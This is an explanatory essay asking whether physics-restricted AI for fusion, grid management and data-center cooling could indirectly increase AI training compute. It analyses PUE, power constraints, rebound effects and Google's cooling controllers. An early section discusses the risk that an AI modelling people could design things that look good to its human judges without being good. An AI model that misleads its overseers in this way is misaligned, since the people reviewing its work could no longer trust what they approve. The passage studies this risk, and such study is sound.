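# AI for fusion, power grids and data-center cooling as an indirect source of AI computing power

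## How electricity becomes computing power for AI training

Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. Such programs control the magnets of experimental fusion machines, forecast how much current a power line can carry, and set the pumps and fans that cool data centers. They take in measurements and put out control signals. *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide by Ostrovsky of the research institute Epoch AI, distinguishes them from large language models (LLMs), the text-trained systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. LLMs are the fastest-growing source of AI's energy demand, and the power needed to train the largest has roughly doubled every year.

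The two kinds of AI may therefore be connected through the electricity supply. An AI that knows only physics might speed up AI in general by easing its need for electricity. Its contribution would be an indirect compute input, meaning an advance outside computing that increases the computing power available for AI.

### An AI confined to physics

A physics-restricted AI learns from and works on only physical and engineering problems. It has no models of people, itself or machine learning. A program that runs a cooling plant meets this definition today only because it is small, but people who favor the restriction have far more capable systems in mind.

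They expect such systems to be safer mainly because a system without knowledge of people is poorly equipped to mislead them. Kumar and Garrabrant, two AI safety researchers, illustrated this in their 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models* with an AI that designs a transit system for a new city. People have to judge the design before they build it. If the AI has learned what people approve of, its design may appeal to the judges without being good. If it has learned only about transit, a design that looks good to them is stronger evidence that the design is good. They also expect programming errors to do less damage, since the very worst outcomes seem to depend on information about people.

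These arguments are from first principles, and Kumar and Garrabrant call them indecisive. They also address only what a system might do to the people who oversee it, not how people might use its output. For example, a fusion controller that could never deceive its operators might still help produce electricity that a company uses to train AI systems capable of deception.

### The compute identity

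Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training an AI model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Recent frontier models, the largest and most capable of their time, took around 10^26. By Ostrovsky's arithmetic, everyone on Earth doing one operation per second would need about 400 million years to finish. One equation connects this number to the electricity supply:

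**training compute = (site power / PUE) × operations per joule × share of peak speed achieved × training time**

A watt is one joule per second, so multiplying watts by operations per joule gives operations per second. Multiplying that by the running time in seconds gives total operations.

Site power is the power a data center can draw from the grid or its own generators. Fusion would increase it by adding generation. Better grid software would increase it by getting more power through existing lines, or make it available sooner by shortening the studies that new users must wait for before connecting. A data center can also get a larger grid connection by agreeing to cut its draw for some hours on request.

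Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the total power a data center draws divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. Cooling is a large part of the overhead, so better cooling lowers PUE.

The number of operations per joule depends on the chips, the servers around them and the number format. Chips do more operations per joule with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones.

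Utilization, the share of peak speed that chips achieve, accounts for the time they spend waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs. People who write training software and design networks work on raising it. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that Epoch AI prepared for the Electric Power Research Institute, found no clear trend in utilization.

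Developers choose how long to train a model, within limits. Many recent frontier runs lasted close to 100 days. EPRI cites an estimate that no run should last longer than 14 or 15 months, because a competitor who starts later with better hardware and methods would overtake the developer.

Because the factors multiply, a 10% increase in any of them except PUE gives 10% more compute if the others stay the same. The equation does not show how changing one factor affects the others. For example, EPRI warns that a jump in chip efficiency might lead developers to train larger models instead of using less power.

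It also does not show whether electricity limits training. When a developer has not published its training compute, Epoch prefers to count the operations from the model's design and training data. If it lacks those details, it can multiply chip-days by peak speed and utilization, without using an electricity figure. For iGPT-L, an image model from 2020, 2,500 days of chip time at a peak of 125 trillion operations per second and an assumed 30% utilization gave 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. This chip-based estimate agrees with the identity when chips fill a site up to its power limit, but at a half-empty site only the chip count gives the right answer.

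### Watts, joules and hot afternoons

Power is the rate at which energy is used, measured in watts. Energy is the total used over time, measured in joules or kilowatt-hours. A site that draws 100 megawatts (MW) for 100 days uses 240 million kilowatt-hours. The grid connection limits how much power a site can draw at once. Saving energy at any time lowers the bill, but it makes room for more chips only if it reduces the site's peak draw. Epoch AI puts average consumption at large AI data centers at 60–80% of capacity, so a site can have energy to spare over the year and still have no spare power at its peak.

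Companies usually publish average PUE, which is a facility's energy use over some period divided by that of its computing equipment. Peak PUE, the ratio at maximum load, determines how many chips a fixed connection can power. In its *Methodology*, Epoch AI expects peak PUE to be slightly higher than the average, because cooling uses the most power on hot summer days. Google's data centers averaged 1.09 in 2025. For peak PUE, Epoch assumes 1.2 at the largest cloud companies, including Google, and 1.4 elsewhere unless it has better evidence for a site.

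Suppose a learned controller lowers a site's average PUE from 1.15 to 1.10 by running the chillers more efficiently on mild days, but doesn't lower it on the hottest afternoon of the year. The operator saves money but can't add chips unless it is willing to slow the chips down on that afternoon. Cutting peak PUE from 1.4 to 1.2, by contrast, would raise the power available for computing by 17% on the same connection. PUE can't fall below 1 by definition, so even perfect cooling with no other losses could add at most 40% at a site that starts from 1.4, or 20% at one that starts from 1.2.

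### Following 100 megawatts to the chips

Epoch AI has estimated where the power goes in a frontier data center at full load, based largely on Nvidia's specifications for its GB200 systems. The figures below apply those estimates to a 100 MW grid connection.

| Stage | Overhead factor | Power that arrives | What the power lost on the way feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | – | 100 MW | – |
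| All computing equipment | 1.4 (peak PUE) | 71.4 MW | Cooling, lighting, electrical losses |
| Servers | 1.14 | 62.7 MW | Switches between servers, management machines |
| AI chips | 1.53 | 41.0 MW | Ordinary processors, links and storage inside the servers |

The three factors multiply to 2.44, so about 41% of the electricity reaches the chips that do the training. Cooling and the other building loads take 29 MW. The equipment around the chips takes slightly more, about 30 MW, which better cooling would not reduce.

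The peak PUE is probably the least certain number in the table. Epoch averaged two figures, 1.44 from the Uptime Institute for data centers above 30 MW and 1.35 from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, and both appear to be ordinary PUE figures used in place of peak ones. Epoch also notes that the efficiency of air-cooled and water-cooled chillers can differ by a factor of two. If the peak PUE were 1.2, the chips would get 48 MW.

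There is one real site for comparison. According to EPRI, the xAI data center in Memphis that trained Grok 3 had a peak capacity of about 150 MW for 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 700 watts each, the chips account for 70 MW, or 47% of the total. A working range of 40% to 50% seems fair for the chips' share of peak capacity.

The rest of the identity turns those 41 MW into a training run. Nvidia's B200 chip has a rating of 1,000 watts and performs about 4.5 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit format, which comes to 4.5 trillion operations per joule at the chip. The identity counts joules at the computing equipment, so the server and network overheads bring this down to about 2.6 trillion. With 35% utilization and 100 days of training:

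71.4 million watts × 2.6 trillion operations per joule × 0.35 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP

That is somewhat more than the roughly 4 × 10^26 FLOP that EPRI gives for Grok 3, and the 100 MW site uses only two-thirds as much power as Grok 3's site. The comparison overstates the newer chip's advantage if Grok 3 trained in 16-bit format, as most models of its time did, because the 100 MW site would deliver about half as much computation in that format. As a rule of thumb, each extra megawatt at the grid connection provides about 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP per 100-day run, provided somebody buys the chips to use it.

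### Cheap electricity and available electricity

Cheaper power, the usual promise of energy advances, would do little for AI training, because a company that can afford the chips can also afford the electricity. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a data center at about $30 billion per gigawatt (1,000 MW) of total facility power. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, near the bottom of the range for US electricity prices since 2000 in Ostrovsky's guide, running a gigawatt data center at full power for a year takes $1.3 billion of electricity. Halving that price would save about $660 million a year, around 2% of the cost of building the site.

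An AI company also needs to get the electricity at a particular site by a particular date. Ostrovsky reports that grid connection points have been the bottleneck for AI companies, and that many have turned to on-site gas generation to get around it. The relevant quantity is time to power, the wait between deciding to build a data center and having electricity at the site. A new plant that lowers prices across a region doesn't help a finished data center that has no connection. A faster grid study might bring the same data center into use a year earlier without any extra generation. In the identity, site power would arrive sooner, and the training time of each run would stay the same.

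### The argument in five premises

For a physics-restricted AI to speed up AI by way of electricity, all of the following have to hold, at least in part.

1. Electricity limits training compute. It has to be the binding constraint, the input whose increase would raise output now. If developers are short of chips, money or data instead, extra site power sits unused.

2. Physics-restricted AI can bring energy or cooling advances sooner than people alone would. Only the counterfactual contribution counts here, which is the part of an advance that would not have come, or not as soon, without AI. Engineers were improving chillers and fusion machines long before they had machine learning to help.

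3. These advances become usable megawatts at data centers within a few years. A better controller for a fusion plasma is worth nothing to a data center until somebody builds a power plant around it and connects the plant.

4. Data-center operators fill the megawatts with chips and use them for training. By Epoch's estimate, servers and networks cost about $26 billion per gigawatt of computing power, so this step is expensive. Training also competes with inference, the work of answering users. EPRI cites a report that OpenAI's projected compute spending for 2024 came to $3 billion for training, $2 billion for inference and $1 billion for research computing. Most research and development compute goes to experiments and abandoned models. In Ostrovsky's guide, final training runs account for less than a quarter of it at each of three developers, OpenAI among them.

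5. The gain is large or early enough to matter beside better chips. Operations per joule sits in the same equation as site power and rises by roughly a third every year. At that rate, chip designers match the 17% gain from a much better cooling system in a little over six months.

Most of these premises can be partly true, and the fractions multiply. If a grid advance frees 100 MW for data centers, a quarter of that gain is due to machine learning, and half of the new capacity goes to training, then physics-restricted AI has contributed the equivalent of 12.5 MW to training, of which about 5 MW reaches the chips. Over 100 days, that yields about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, an eighth of what the full 100 MW would have yielded. The quarter and the half are illustrative, but similar discounts apply to any headline figure in megawatts.

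## Whether electricity limits AI training

Suppose a developer owns chips for a 1 GW data center but can draw only 0.8 GW of electricity, so a fifth of the chips stay off. Another 0.1 GW would let the developer switch on half of the idle chips, which would raise computing by 12.5%. Each megawatt supports 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP over a 100-day run, so the extra electricity would add 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP, more than Grok 3's entire training used. Buying more chips would add no computing, because there would be no electricity to run them.

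Now suppose the developer can draw 1 GW but owns chips for only 0.8 GW. Another 0.1 GW of electricity adds no computing power, while chips for another 0.1 GW add the same 12.5%. Chips are the binding constraint in this case, whereas electricity is the binding constraint for a developer with idle chips.

Real power shortages rarely leave chips idle like this, because idle chips are expensive. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the 0.2 GW of idle chips would mean about $3.7 billion of unused servers and networks. A company that sees a power shortage coming orders fewer chips or rents space elsewhere. Outsiders can't count the chips it didn't order, so they have to judge the shortage from forecasts, waiting times, prices and what companies will pay to get around the grid.

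### What the demand forecasts measure

EPRI and Epoch AI forecast the power needed for the largest training run from the growth of its compute. To get the yearly growth in power, they divided the growth in compute by the growth in run length and in hardware efficiency. At recent rates, that is 4 / (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.3 times a year. For the forecast, they assumed that compute would keep growing 4.2 times a year, while efficiency would improve by 33–52% a year and runs would lengthen by 10–20% a year. Across many random combinations of values from these ranges, power grew 2.2 to 2.9 times a year, starting from about 100 MW in early 2025. Most of that range is above the historical rate because they expect run length to grow more slowly than it has so far.

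One set of projections for all AI data centers in the United States extends four trends in chip stocks, chip production and company investment. These projections may start too low, because they assume 10 GW of AI capacity worldwide in 2025, half of it American, whereas Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the world total at about 30 GW by the last quarter of that year. A few months of growth would explain only a small part of the difference.

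Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, used shipments of servers and AI chips to estimate how many would be running each year, then multiplied by their average power draw and by PUE. They projected that all US data centers, AI or not, would use 649 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours) in 2030, or 11.8% of the country's electricity, up from 192 TWh in 2024. Setting all the uncertain inputs low, then all high, gave a range of 521 to 843 TWh. The largest single uncertainty was how heavily the servers that answer user requests will be used and how much power they draw when idle. Higher values for both raised the estimate to 782 TWh.

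Using 649 TWh in a year means drawing an average of 74 GW. Data centers use only about half of their grid connection capacity on average, so Smith and colleagues estimate that they would need 148 GW of connections. The table compares this estimate with the other projections, including one from Anthropic, the developer of Claude.

| What the figure covers | Source | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
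| One frontier training run | EPRI | 1–2 GW | 4–16 GW |
| US AI data centers | EPRI | – | 30–70 GW |
| US AI data centers | Anthropic | At least 50 GW | – |
| US AI data centers, if recent growth continues | Ostrovsky | – | 100 GW |
| Grid connections for all US data centers | Smith and colleagues | – | 148 GW |

These are estimates of the electricity that companies would use if they could get it. EPRI did not model supply limits in detail, and Smith and colleagues left out changes in the availability of grid power. A forecast of 50 GW therefore can't show that there will be a shortage.

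Since mid-2024, the power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI. That is 2.3 times a year, slightly faster than the long-run growth in power for frontier training. Computing capacity at the largest site has grown faster, doubling every seven months according to a separate Epoch AI dataset, because the chips also improved. If electricity were already holding back the leading developers, the largest sites should be growing more slowly than before, and so far they aren't. But their owners secured the power some time ago, so a shortage of new connections in 2026 would slow this trend only in later years.

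### Signs of a power shortage

In *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, McGeady, Majkut and colleagues (2025) call electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on US computing capacity. The paper is often cited for this claim, but they present it as a premise and did not set out to test it.

AI developers make similar statements. Anthropic describes meeting AI's power needs as a significant challenge because the energy industry got used to two decades in which US electricity demand grew by less than 1% a year. In 2025 OpenAI urged the White House to aim for 100 GW of new generating capacity a year, about twice what the country added in 2024. Developers know their own construction schedules better than outsiders do, but they also want faster permits and public help with the grid, so they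 have a reason to describe the problem as severe.

Waiting times are better evidence of whether electricity limits AI training. Epoch AI (2025) found that a company can build a gigawatt-scale data center in two years or less. Connecting one to the grid takes years, and building new generation can take more than five, according to SemiAnalysis's *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from New York University's research institute NYU DRI, puts the wait for a large electrical transformer at four to five years, up from 24 to 30 months before the AI build-out. It also reports that the utility AEP Ohio has paused all new data-center connections.

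The same article claims that nearly half of the 12 GW of US data-center capacity planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation. SemiAnalysis disputes such claims in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity is Canceled*, and its own models already allow for delays. The figure also combines delays with cancellations, and the difference between them matters most here because a site that opens six months late can still be used to train models.

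The most persuasive evidence that electricity is a constraint is that companies are buying equipment for their own power plants. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding equipment orders for plants that will serve AI data centers directly, about 20 GW of it from the second quarter of 2026. These plants cost more than a grid connection used to and lack a large network's economies of scale. Few companies would want to run one if the local utility could connect them on time. Utilities also increasingly require the largest data-center companies to bring their own supply before they can connect, according to the University of Houston.

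SemiAnalysis sells its order data to investors and suppliers, so it gains from interest in this market, but the named projects are large. OpenAI is about to open a 1.4 GW site in Shackelford County, Texas, that runs on more than 500 gas engines. Google, long reluctant to burn gas on site, is installing 930 MW of off-grid turbines at another campus.

### Ways around the grid

These purchases also show that buyers can get around a slow grid by spending money. *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025), an essay listed in Epoch AI's overview, argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky also thinks US power supply will probably keep up.

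Developers could pay much more for electricity than they do. A 1 GW data center that draws 70% of its capacity on average uses about $0.9 billion of electricity a year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. If it cost $30 billion to build and everything in it lasts five years, the hardware and buildings cost $6 billion a year, and electricity is about 13% of the total. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has estimated that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information, which would lower electricity's share to about 8%. Counting interest and researchers' salaries would lower it further. Doubling the electricity price would therefore raise the cost of a training run by roughly a tenth, which wouldn't stop a company that plans to quadruple its compute.

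A private power plant is also affordable at this scale. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that one costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, which adds around 12% to the cost of the data center. They calculate that a gigawatt of equipment can earn $100 billion a year from selling access to models, enough to cover the plant's cost in 20 days.

That looks too high as an average. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $47 billion in May 2026, and a rival estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 GW of capacity at the end of 2025. Even if it had added no capacity since then, its revenue would be about $34 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, two months of revenue would pay for the plant. The argument still holds, because a year's delay costs far more than the plant.

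Building a private power plant is still difficult. Lenders want a customer with a long contract, the customer wants a believable opening date, and the developer can't promise a date until it has money for equipment deposits. Air permits can take a year or more even in the fastest states. xAI put the power plant for its second Memphis data center across the state line in Mississippi, where the turbines could run as temporary units for up to 12 months without an air permit. Late pipelines and labor shortages have delayed other projects. Holbrook and colleagues expect about 3 GW of US computing equipment to run on private plants by the end of 2026, a small fraction of the 75 GW on order.

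The supply of generating equipment probably limits data centers less than the backlog for gas turbines suggests. The major manufacturers can't deliver new turbines until at least 2029, according to Energy Central, a trade site for the power industry. Data-center companies have turned to piston engines and fuel cells instead. The number of manufacturers with off-grid orders of several hundred megawatts rose from 12 to 22 in a year.

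Energy Central argues for solar panels with batteries. Peak solar output on Texas's main grid grew from 4 to 29.8 GW between December 2020 and September 2025, Works in Progress reports. The value of electricity at 1 p.m. fell from 93% to 39% of its value in the most expensive hour of the day. Midday power is now abundant in Texas, and batteries can carry some of it into the evening. But Ostrovsky notes that batteries run down after a few hours, and a 100-day training run needs power through every night and cloudy week. For now, it is easier to use solar to reduce the gas a site burns than to replace its gas plant.

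### Training in several places at once

Developers can also split a run between data centers. Each site trains on its own share of the data, and the sites exchange updates so that they all work on the same model. Google trained its Gemini models across several metropolitan areas, and has reportedly built clusters with sites 15 to 50 miles apart. EPRI considers longer distances feasible too, but they require extensive fiber-optic links, and training loses some efficiency while sites wait for each other.

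In October 2025, Sevilla and Troynikov of Epoch AI worked out how to spread a 10 GW training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. Each site would need less than 1 GW, a size companies are already building. Doing the whole run at one site would take more power than the largest US power plant can generate, which is about 7 GW. Sevilla and Troynikov expect developers to build sites of several gigawatts before they spread training this widely, presumably because one large site is simpler if enough power is available.

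Splitting a training run across several sites eases the power limit at any one substation. It adds no electricity or chips, so it helps only where each site has some power to spare.

### Chips and money

If the power problem went away, chip supply might hold developers back almost as much. The market for AI chips is "currently constrained by die supply", according to Smith and colleagues, citing the market analysts at IDC. A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. A finished AI chip also needs stacks of very fast memory and advanced packaging, the manufacturing step that joins the memory and the silicon into one unit. A shortage of any of the three delays the whole chip, but Smith and colleagues offer direct evidence only about dies.

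Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to install new hardware in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year. At that company, at least, chips weren't sitting in warehouses for lack of electricity. The hourly price of renting a chip also rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. The increase shows that running chips were in short supply, but not whether the shortage was of chips or of electricity to run them.

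OpenAI's growth is hard to reconcile with a severe power limit. Its data-center capacity roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, while complaints about the grid became common.

Money is the other possible limit on AI training. The Information names capital as the main bottleneck, drawing on a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These companies borrow heavily to buy chips and rent them out, so their view may not apply to the largest developers. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's build-out and concluded that finance is unlikely to be the limit soon. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part of the chip debt, which the chip designer Broadcom backs, and 8.5% on a smaller part without that backing. The same analysis treats a site with a large power connection and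 permits as a scarce asset in its own right.

This could change within a few years. Spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year. The leading developers have so far grown their compute faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI estimates that once that share can't grow much further, quadrupling their compute each year would require total spending to more than double annually.

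Epoch AI's earlier studies differ on whether power or chips will limit AI training first. One found that the power needs of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every year, and extrapolated the trend to a 9 GW machine in 2030. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reported the study's conclusion that chips and capital would probably be available but power might not. In another study, of a national project that pools the country's computing, Epoch AI expected power to be less of a bottleneck than chips "for a while". Both can be right, since a government could direct electricity to one project in ways no company can.

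China resembles the second developer in the example, with spare power but too few chips. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and has been adding generating capacity far faster, but US export controls restrict its access to the best chips. In Epoch AI's dataset, China had 15% of the world's AI supercomputing performance and the United States had 75%. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, built with the company's own chips, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest US site, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A better fusion reactor would do very little for AI training in China until the country has more chips.

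### Dear, short or late

People who say AI has a power problem may mean that electricity is too expensive, that there isn't enough of it, or that it arrives too late. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for all three.

Electricity has become more expensive in some places but not in others. Ostrovsky reports that wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and that an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centers. Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy found that between 2019 and 2025, prices rose sharply in California, Maine and Maryland but fell in real terms in Iowa, Nebraska and Nevada. Iowa has one of the highest concentrations of data centers in the country. High prices matter a great deal to households, but electricity is roughly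 a tenth of the cost of a training run, so its price doesn't determine how much AI companies train.

Electricity is scarce mostly at certain hours. US coal plants and efficient gas plants ran at 50–55% of capacity over the past decade, according to S&P Global, so they could generate much more over a year. But supply has to match demand at every moment, and S&P Global expects it to be tight in the near term on hot summer afternoons and cold winter mornings. A data center that requires full power every hour of the year needs new capacity to cover the few hours when supply is tightest, so an agreement to cut its draw during those hours can be very valuable.

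The evidence is strongest that electricity limits AI training by arriving late, rather than by being too expensive or scarce. Companies can build a data center faster than they can connect it to the grid, and they are paying billions for private power plants to close the gap. They would stay on the grid if price were the only problem, and the largest sites would have stopped growing if the country couldn't generate enough electricity.

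Electricity therefore limits AI training in the United States in late 2026, mainly by determining when and where new sites open. Chip production probably determines the total amount of AI computing power worldwide. The argument's first premise is partly true, and it applies more strongly to a single company waiting for a grid connection than to the industry as a whole.

The value of an energy advance depends on what would otherwise have happened to the chips. Opening a 1 GW site a year early would add about 2 × 10^28 FLOP if its chips would otherwise have gone unmade or unused. If another site with power would have taken the same chips, the gain is only what the owner saves by avoiding a worse location.

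### Who gets the freed power

Even power that runs new chips may not be used for training, and some new power may go to users outside the AI industry. In the forecast by Smith and colleagues, data centers account for a third of the growth in US electricity demand between 2024 and 2030. If new capacity on the public grid were divided in proportion to that growth, data centers would get 33 MW of every 100 MW. They can probably outbid most other users, but regulators may not let them. By contrast, when a data center saves power behind its own connection, its owner keeps all of it.

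Most AI compute is used outside frontier development. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses a large part of its compute to choose which posts and ads people see.

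Frontier developers have to divide their computing power between training, experiments and serving users. Published figures for this split vary widely, and most are old. EPRI cites a 2022 paper reporting that 60% of Google's machine-learning energy over three years went to inference and 40% to training. Facebook's split that year was 10% for experiments, 20% for training and 70% for inference. In theory, a developer should use about as much computing for training as for inference, because more training can let a model answer equally well with less computing per question, and having more users justifies training a better model.

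Suppose the five leading developers get half of a freed megawatt and divide it as OpenAI planned to divide its spending in 2024, with two-thirds going to training and research and the rest to users. Frontier research and development then receives a third of the megawatt. Final training runs use less than a quarter of that third, or at most about 8% of the megawatt. The one-third share is the better guide to how much the extra power speeds up AI, because developers learn what to train next from experiments and abandoned models.

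These shares are averages, and the next megawatt might be used differently. Frontier developers' compute is growing faster than the industry's, which points to a larger share for them, but demand from paying customers leaves less of it for training. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), Anthropic's servers haven't kept up with demand, and its customers have run into usage limits and outages. A developer in that position loses revenue when it gives new capacity to researchers. A data center built for training can easily end up serving users. Anthropic has since agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, the Memphis site where xAI trained Grok 3. It may pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of a second site.

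Revenue from those users also pays for later training, so the power still contributes to AI progress. But the effect is slower and harder to trace than one would expect from the figure of 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP per megawatt.

### Why savings turn into more computing

Energy economists call it rebound when people spend part of an efficiency gain on more use. A household with a more efficient heater may keep its rooms warmer, and so saves less energy than the engineers expected. In numbers:

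**rebound = 1 − (actual saving / expected saving)**

When a household becomes more energy-efficient, it usually uses only part of the energy it saves for extra heating, because people want only so much heat. A data center with idle chips and a grid connection already at its limit should use nearly all the power it saves to run more of those chips.

For example, a 100 MW site with a peak PUE of 1.4 delivers 71.4 MW to its computing equipment. If better cooling lowers the peak PUE to 1.2 and the operator changes nothing else, the site draws 85.7 MW, an expected saving of 14.3 MW. But if the operator has chips waiting and uses the spare power to raise the computing load to 83.3 MW, the site draws 100 MW again. The actual saving is then zero, a rebound of 100%, and the site does 17% more computing.

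In practice it would fall somewhat short of that because the extra servers need floor space and wiring, installation takes time, and a careful operator keeps a margin for the hottest day.

Developers have tended to use more computing even as AI software has become more efficient. Better training methods have cut the computing needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year, but developers have still increased their total compute about fourfold a year. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek matched leading US models with around a tenth of the training compute, but every large US cloud company still announced a substantial increase in AI investment for that year. It is less certain that more efficient chips would have the same effect. EPRI raises it only as a possibility, chiefly if power limits the scale of training, and reads companies' plans for larger sites as some evidence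 that power doesn't yet. Its forecast assumes steady compute growth, so better efficiency slows the growth in power demand.

At a site with 71.4 MW of chips and no more on the way, better cooling lowers the total power draw to 85.7 MW, and the draw does not rebound. The operator pays less for electricity but does no extra training until more chips arrive.

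## Machine learning and data-center cooling

Cooling is closer to the chips than fusion or the power grid, and saving energy on site requires no new power line or permit. Google has applied neural networks to its cooling plants for more than a decade, so there are also results to check.

### From the chip to the outside air

Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. In an air-cooled data center, fans blow air over the chips, and the warm air then passes over coils carrying cold water. In a liquid-cooled one, coolant runs through a cold plate, a metal block pressed against the chip, and then passes its heat to the building's water in a heat exchanger. Either way the heat ends up in water, and the cooling plant has to move it outdoors.

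In cool weather, a cooling tower alone can supply a data center's cold water. Fans draw air through the warm water, some of the water evaporates, and the rest gets colder. Engineers call this free cooling, although the pumps and fans still use power. Evaporation can't cool water below the wet-bulb temperature, which rises with both heat and humidity. On a hot, humid day, water at that temperature may be too warm for the servers, and the plant has to switch on its chillers. A chiller works like a refrigerator. Its compressor moves heat from the cold water into a second loop of warmer water, which the tower can still cool.

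*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) lists twelve settings that a controller could change at one such plant. The settings include how many chillers, towers and pumps run, how fast the water flows, the temperature to which the towers cool the water, and the temperature of the water leaving each chiller, which can range from 40 to 52°F (4 to 11°C).

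A cooling plant's settings affect one another. Running the cooling towers harder takes more fan power, but it makes the water colder, so the compressors use less power. Fan power rises with the cube of fan speed, so two towers at half speed need only about a quarter of the power of one at full speed. The best combination of settings changes with the weather and the computing load. Most plants follow fixed rules written by engineers, and no set of rules covers every case well.

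### Google's controllers

An early attempt to do better was a neural network that predicted a data center's PUE. In *Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization*, Gao describes training it at Google on about two years of readings taken every five minutes. Its 19 inputs included the computing load, the outdoor temperature and humidity, and the number of pumps, towers and chillers running. Its average error was 0.004 on readings held back for testing. Engineers could use the model to test a setting without changing it in the plant. For example, the model predicted that warming the cooling water by 3°F would lower PUE by about 0.005, and three weeks of operation confirmed this for the hours when the towers alone provided the cooling.

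In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind went from predicting PUE to recommending settings. They trained one group of networks on data from thousands of sensors to predict the site's average future PUE. Two more groups predicted its temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the system could check that its recommendations would keep the site within its operating limits. Staff then changed the settings by hand. Google reported using 40% less energy for cooling in a test at a live data center, with the recommendations switched on for part of the time.

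Google gave this figure in a blog post. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that Lazic and colleagues later criticized it because it had not been peer-reviewed and nobody could reproduce it. Their experiment at Google's data centers, which they documented much more fully, cut cooling costs by 17.9%. They used model-predictive control, which *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes. The controller makes small, safe, random changes to fan speeds and water flow on the server floor, learns a simple linear model of their effects, and uses the model to plan its actions, correcting the plan at every step.

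Google's operators learned some useful habits from the 2016 system, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but found that carrying out its recommendations took too much work. The next version therefore changed the settings itself. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a loop that repeats every five minutes. The networks predict how combinations of settings would affect energy use, and the system discards any combination whose predicted effect is too uncertain. It checks the best remaining one against the operators' limits. The data center's local control system then checks the instruction again before acting on it. Operators can take over at any time, and if the AI breaks a limit, control returns to the ordinary rules.

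When this version started, the plants used 12% less electricity per unit of heat removed than they had before AI control, and nine months later they used about 30% less. Gamble and Gao compared the plants with their own past performance rather than with ordinary rules running during the same months, so repairs or other changes at the sites may account for some of the gain. They had limited the system to a narrow range of settings for safety and expected a wider range to save more.

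### Fifteen percent of the overhead

In 2016, Google announced that the 40% saving on cooling equated to a 15% reduction in PUE overhead, the part of PUE above 1. People often misread the 15% figure. Priestley's *Google uses DeepMind AI for Autonomous Data Centre Cooling*, for example, reported a projected 15% reduction in the energy used by Google's entire data-center fleet.

Cutting a data center's overhead by 15% saves far less power than cutting its total use by 15%. Google's fleet averaged a PUE of 1.12 in 2013, by Gao's figures. At a site with that PUE, each megawatt of computing needs another 0.12 MW of overhead. Cutting the overhead by 15% saves 0.018 MW, which lowers PUE to about 1.10 and the site's total power use by 1.6%. Overhead is less than 11% of the total, so a 15% saving on the total would require cutting the computing itself.

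The two percentages also imply that cooling used little of the site's electricity even before the reduction. If 40% of the cooling energy equals 15% of the overhead, cooling was 37.5% of the overhead, or 4% of the site's electricity at a PUE of 1.12. Most of the rest of the overhead was electrical losses and other loads that no cooling controller can reduce.

Google's later record fits these small numbers. The average power usage effectiveness of its fleet fell from 1.21 in 2008 to 1.12 in 2013, through measures such as keeping hot and cold air apart and using free cooling. Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* gives a 2024 average of 1.09, which covers all the company's large sites in every season once they run steadily. If machine learning caused the whole drop since 2013, it would have given Google 2.8% more computing per kilowatt-hour, but newer buildings surely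 account for some of that drop.

### A trial on commercial chillers

Luo and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind and Google, ran a better-controlled test with Trane, which makes and manages building cooling systems. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions, at a university's chiller plant and at a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Neither site was a data center. Both are harder to cool in one respect, because their heat load changes with the number of people inside, while the load at a Google data center is fairly steady.

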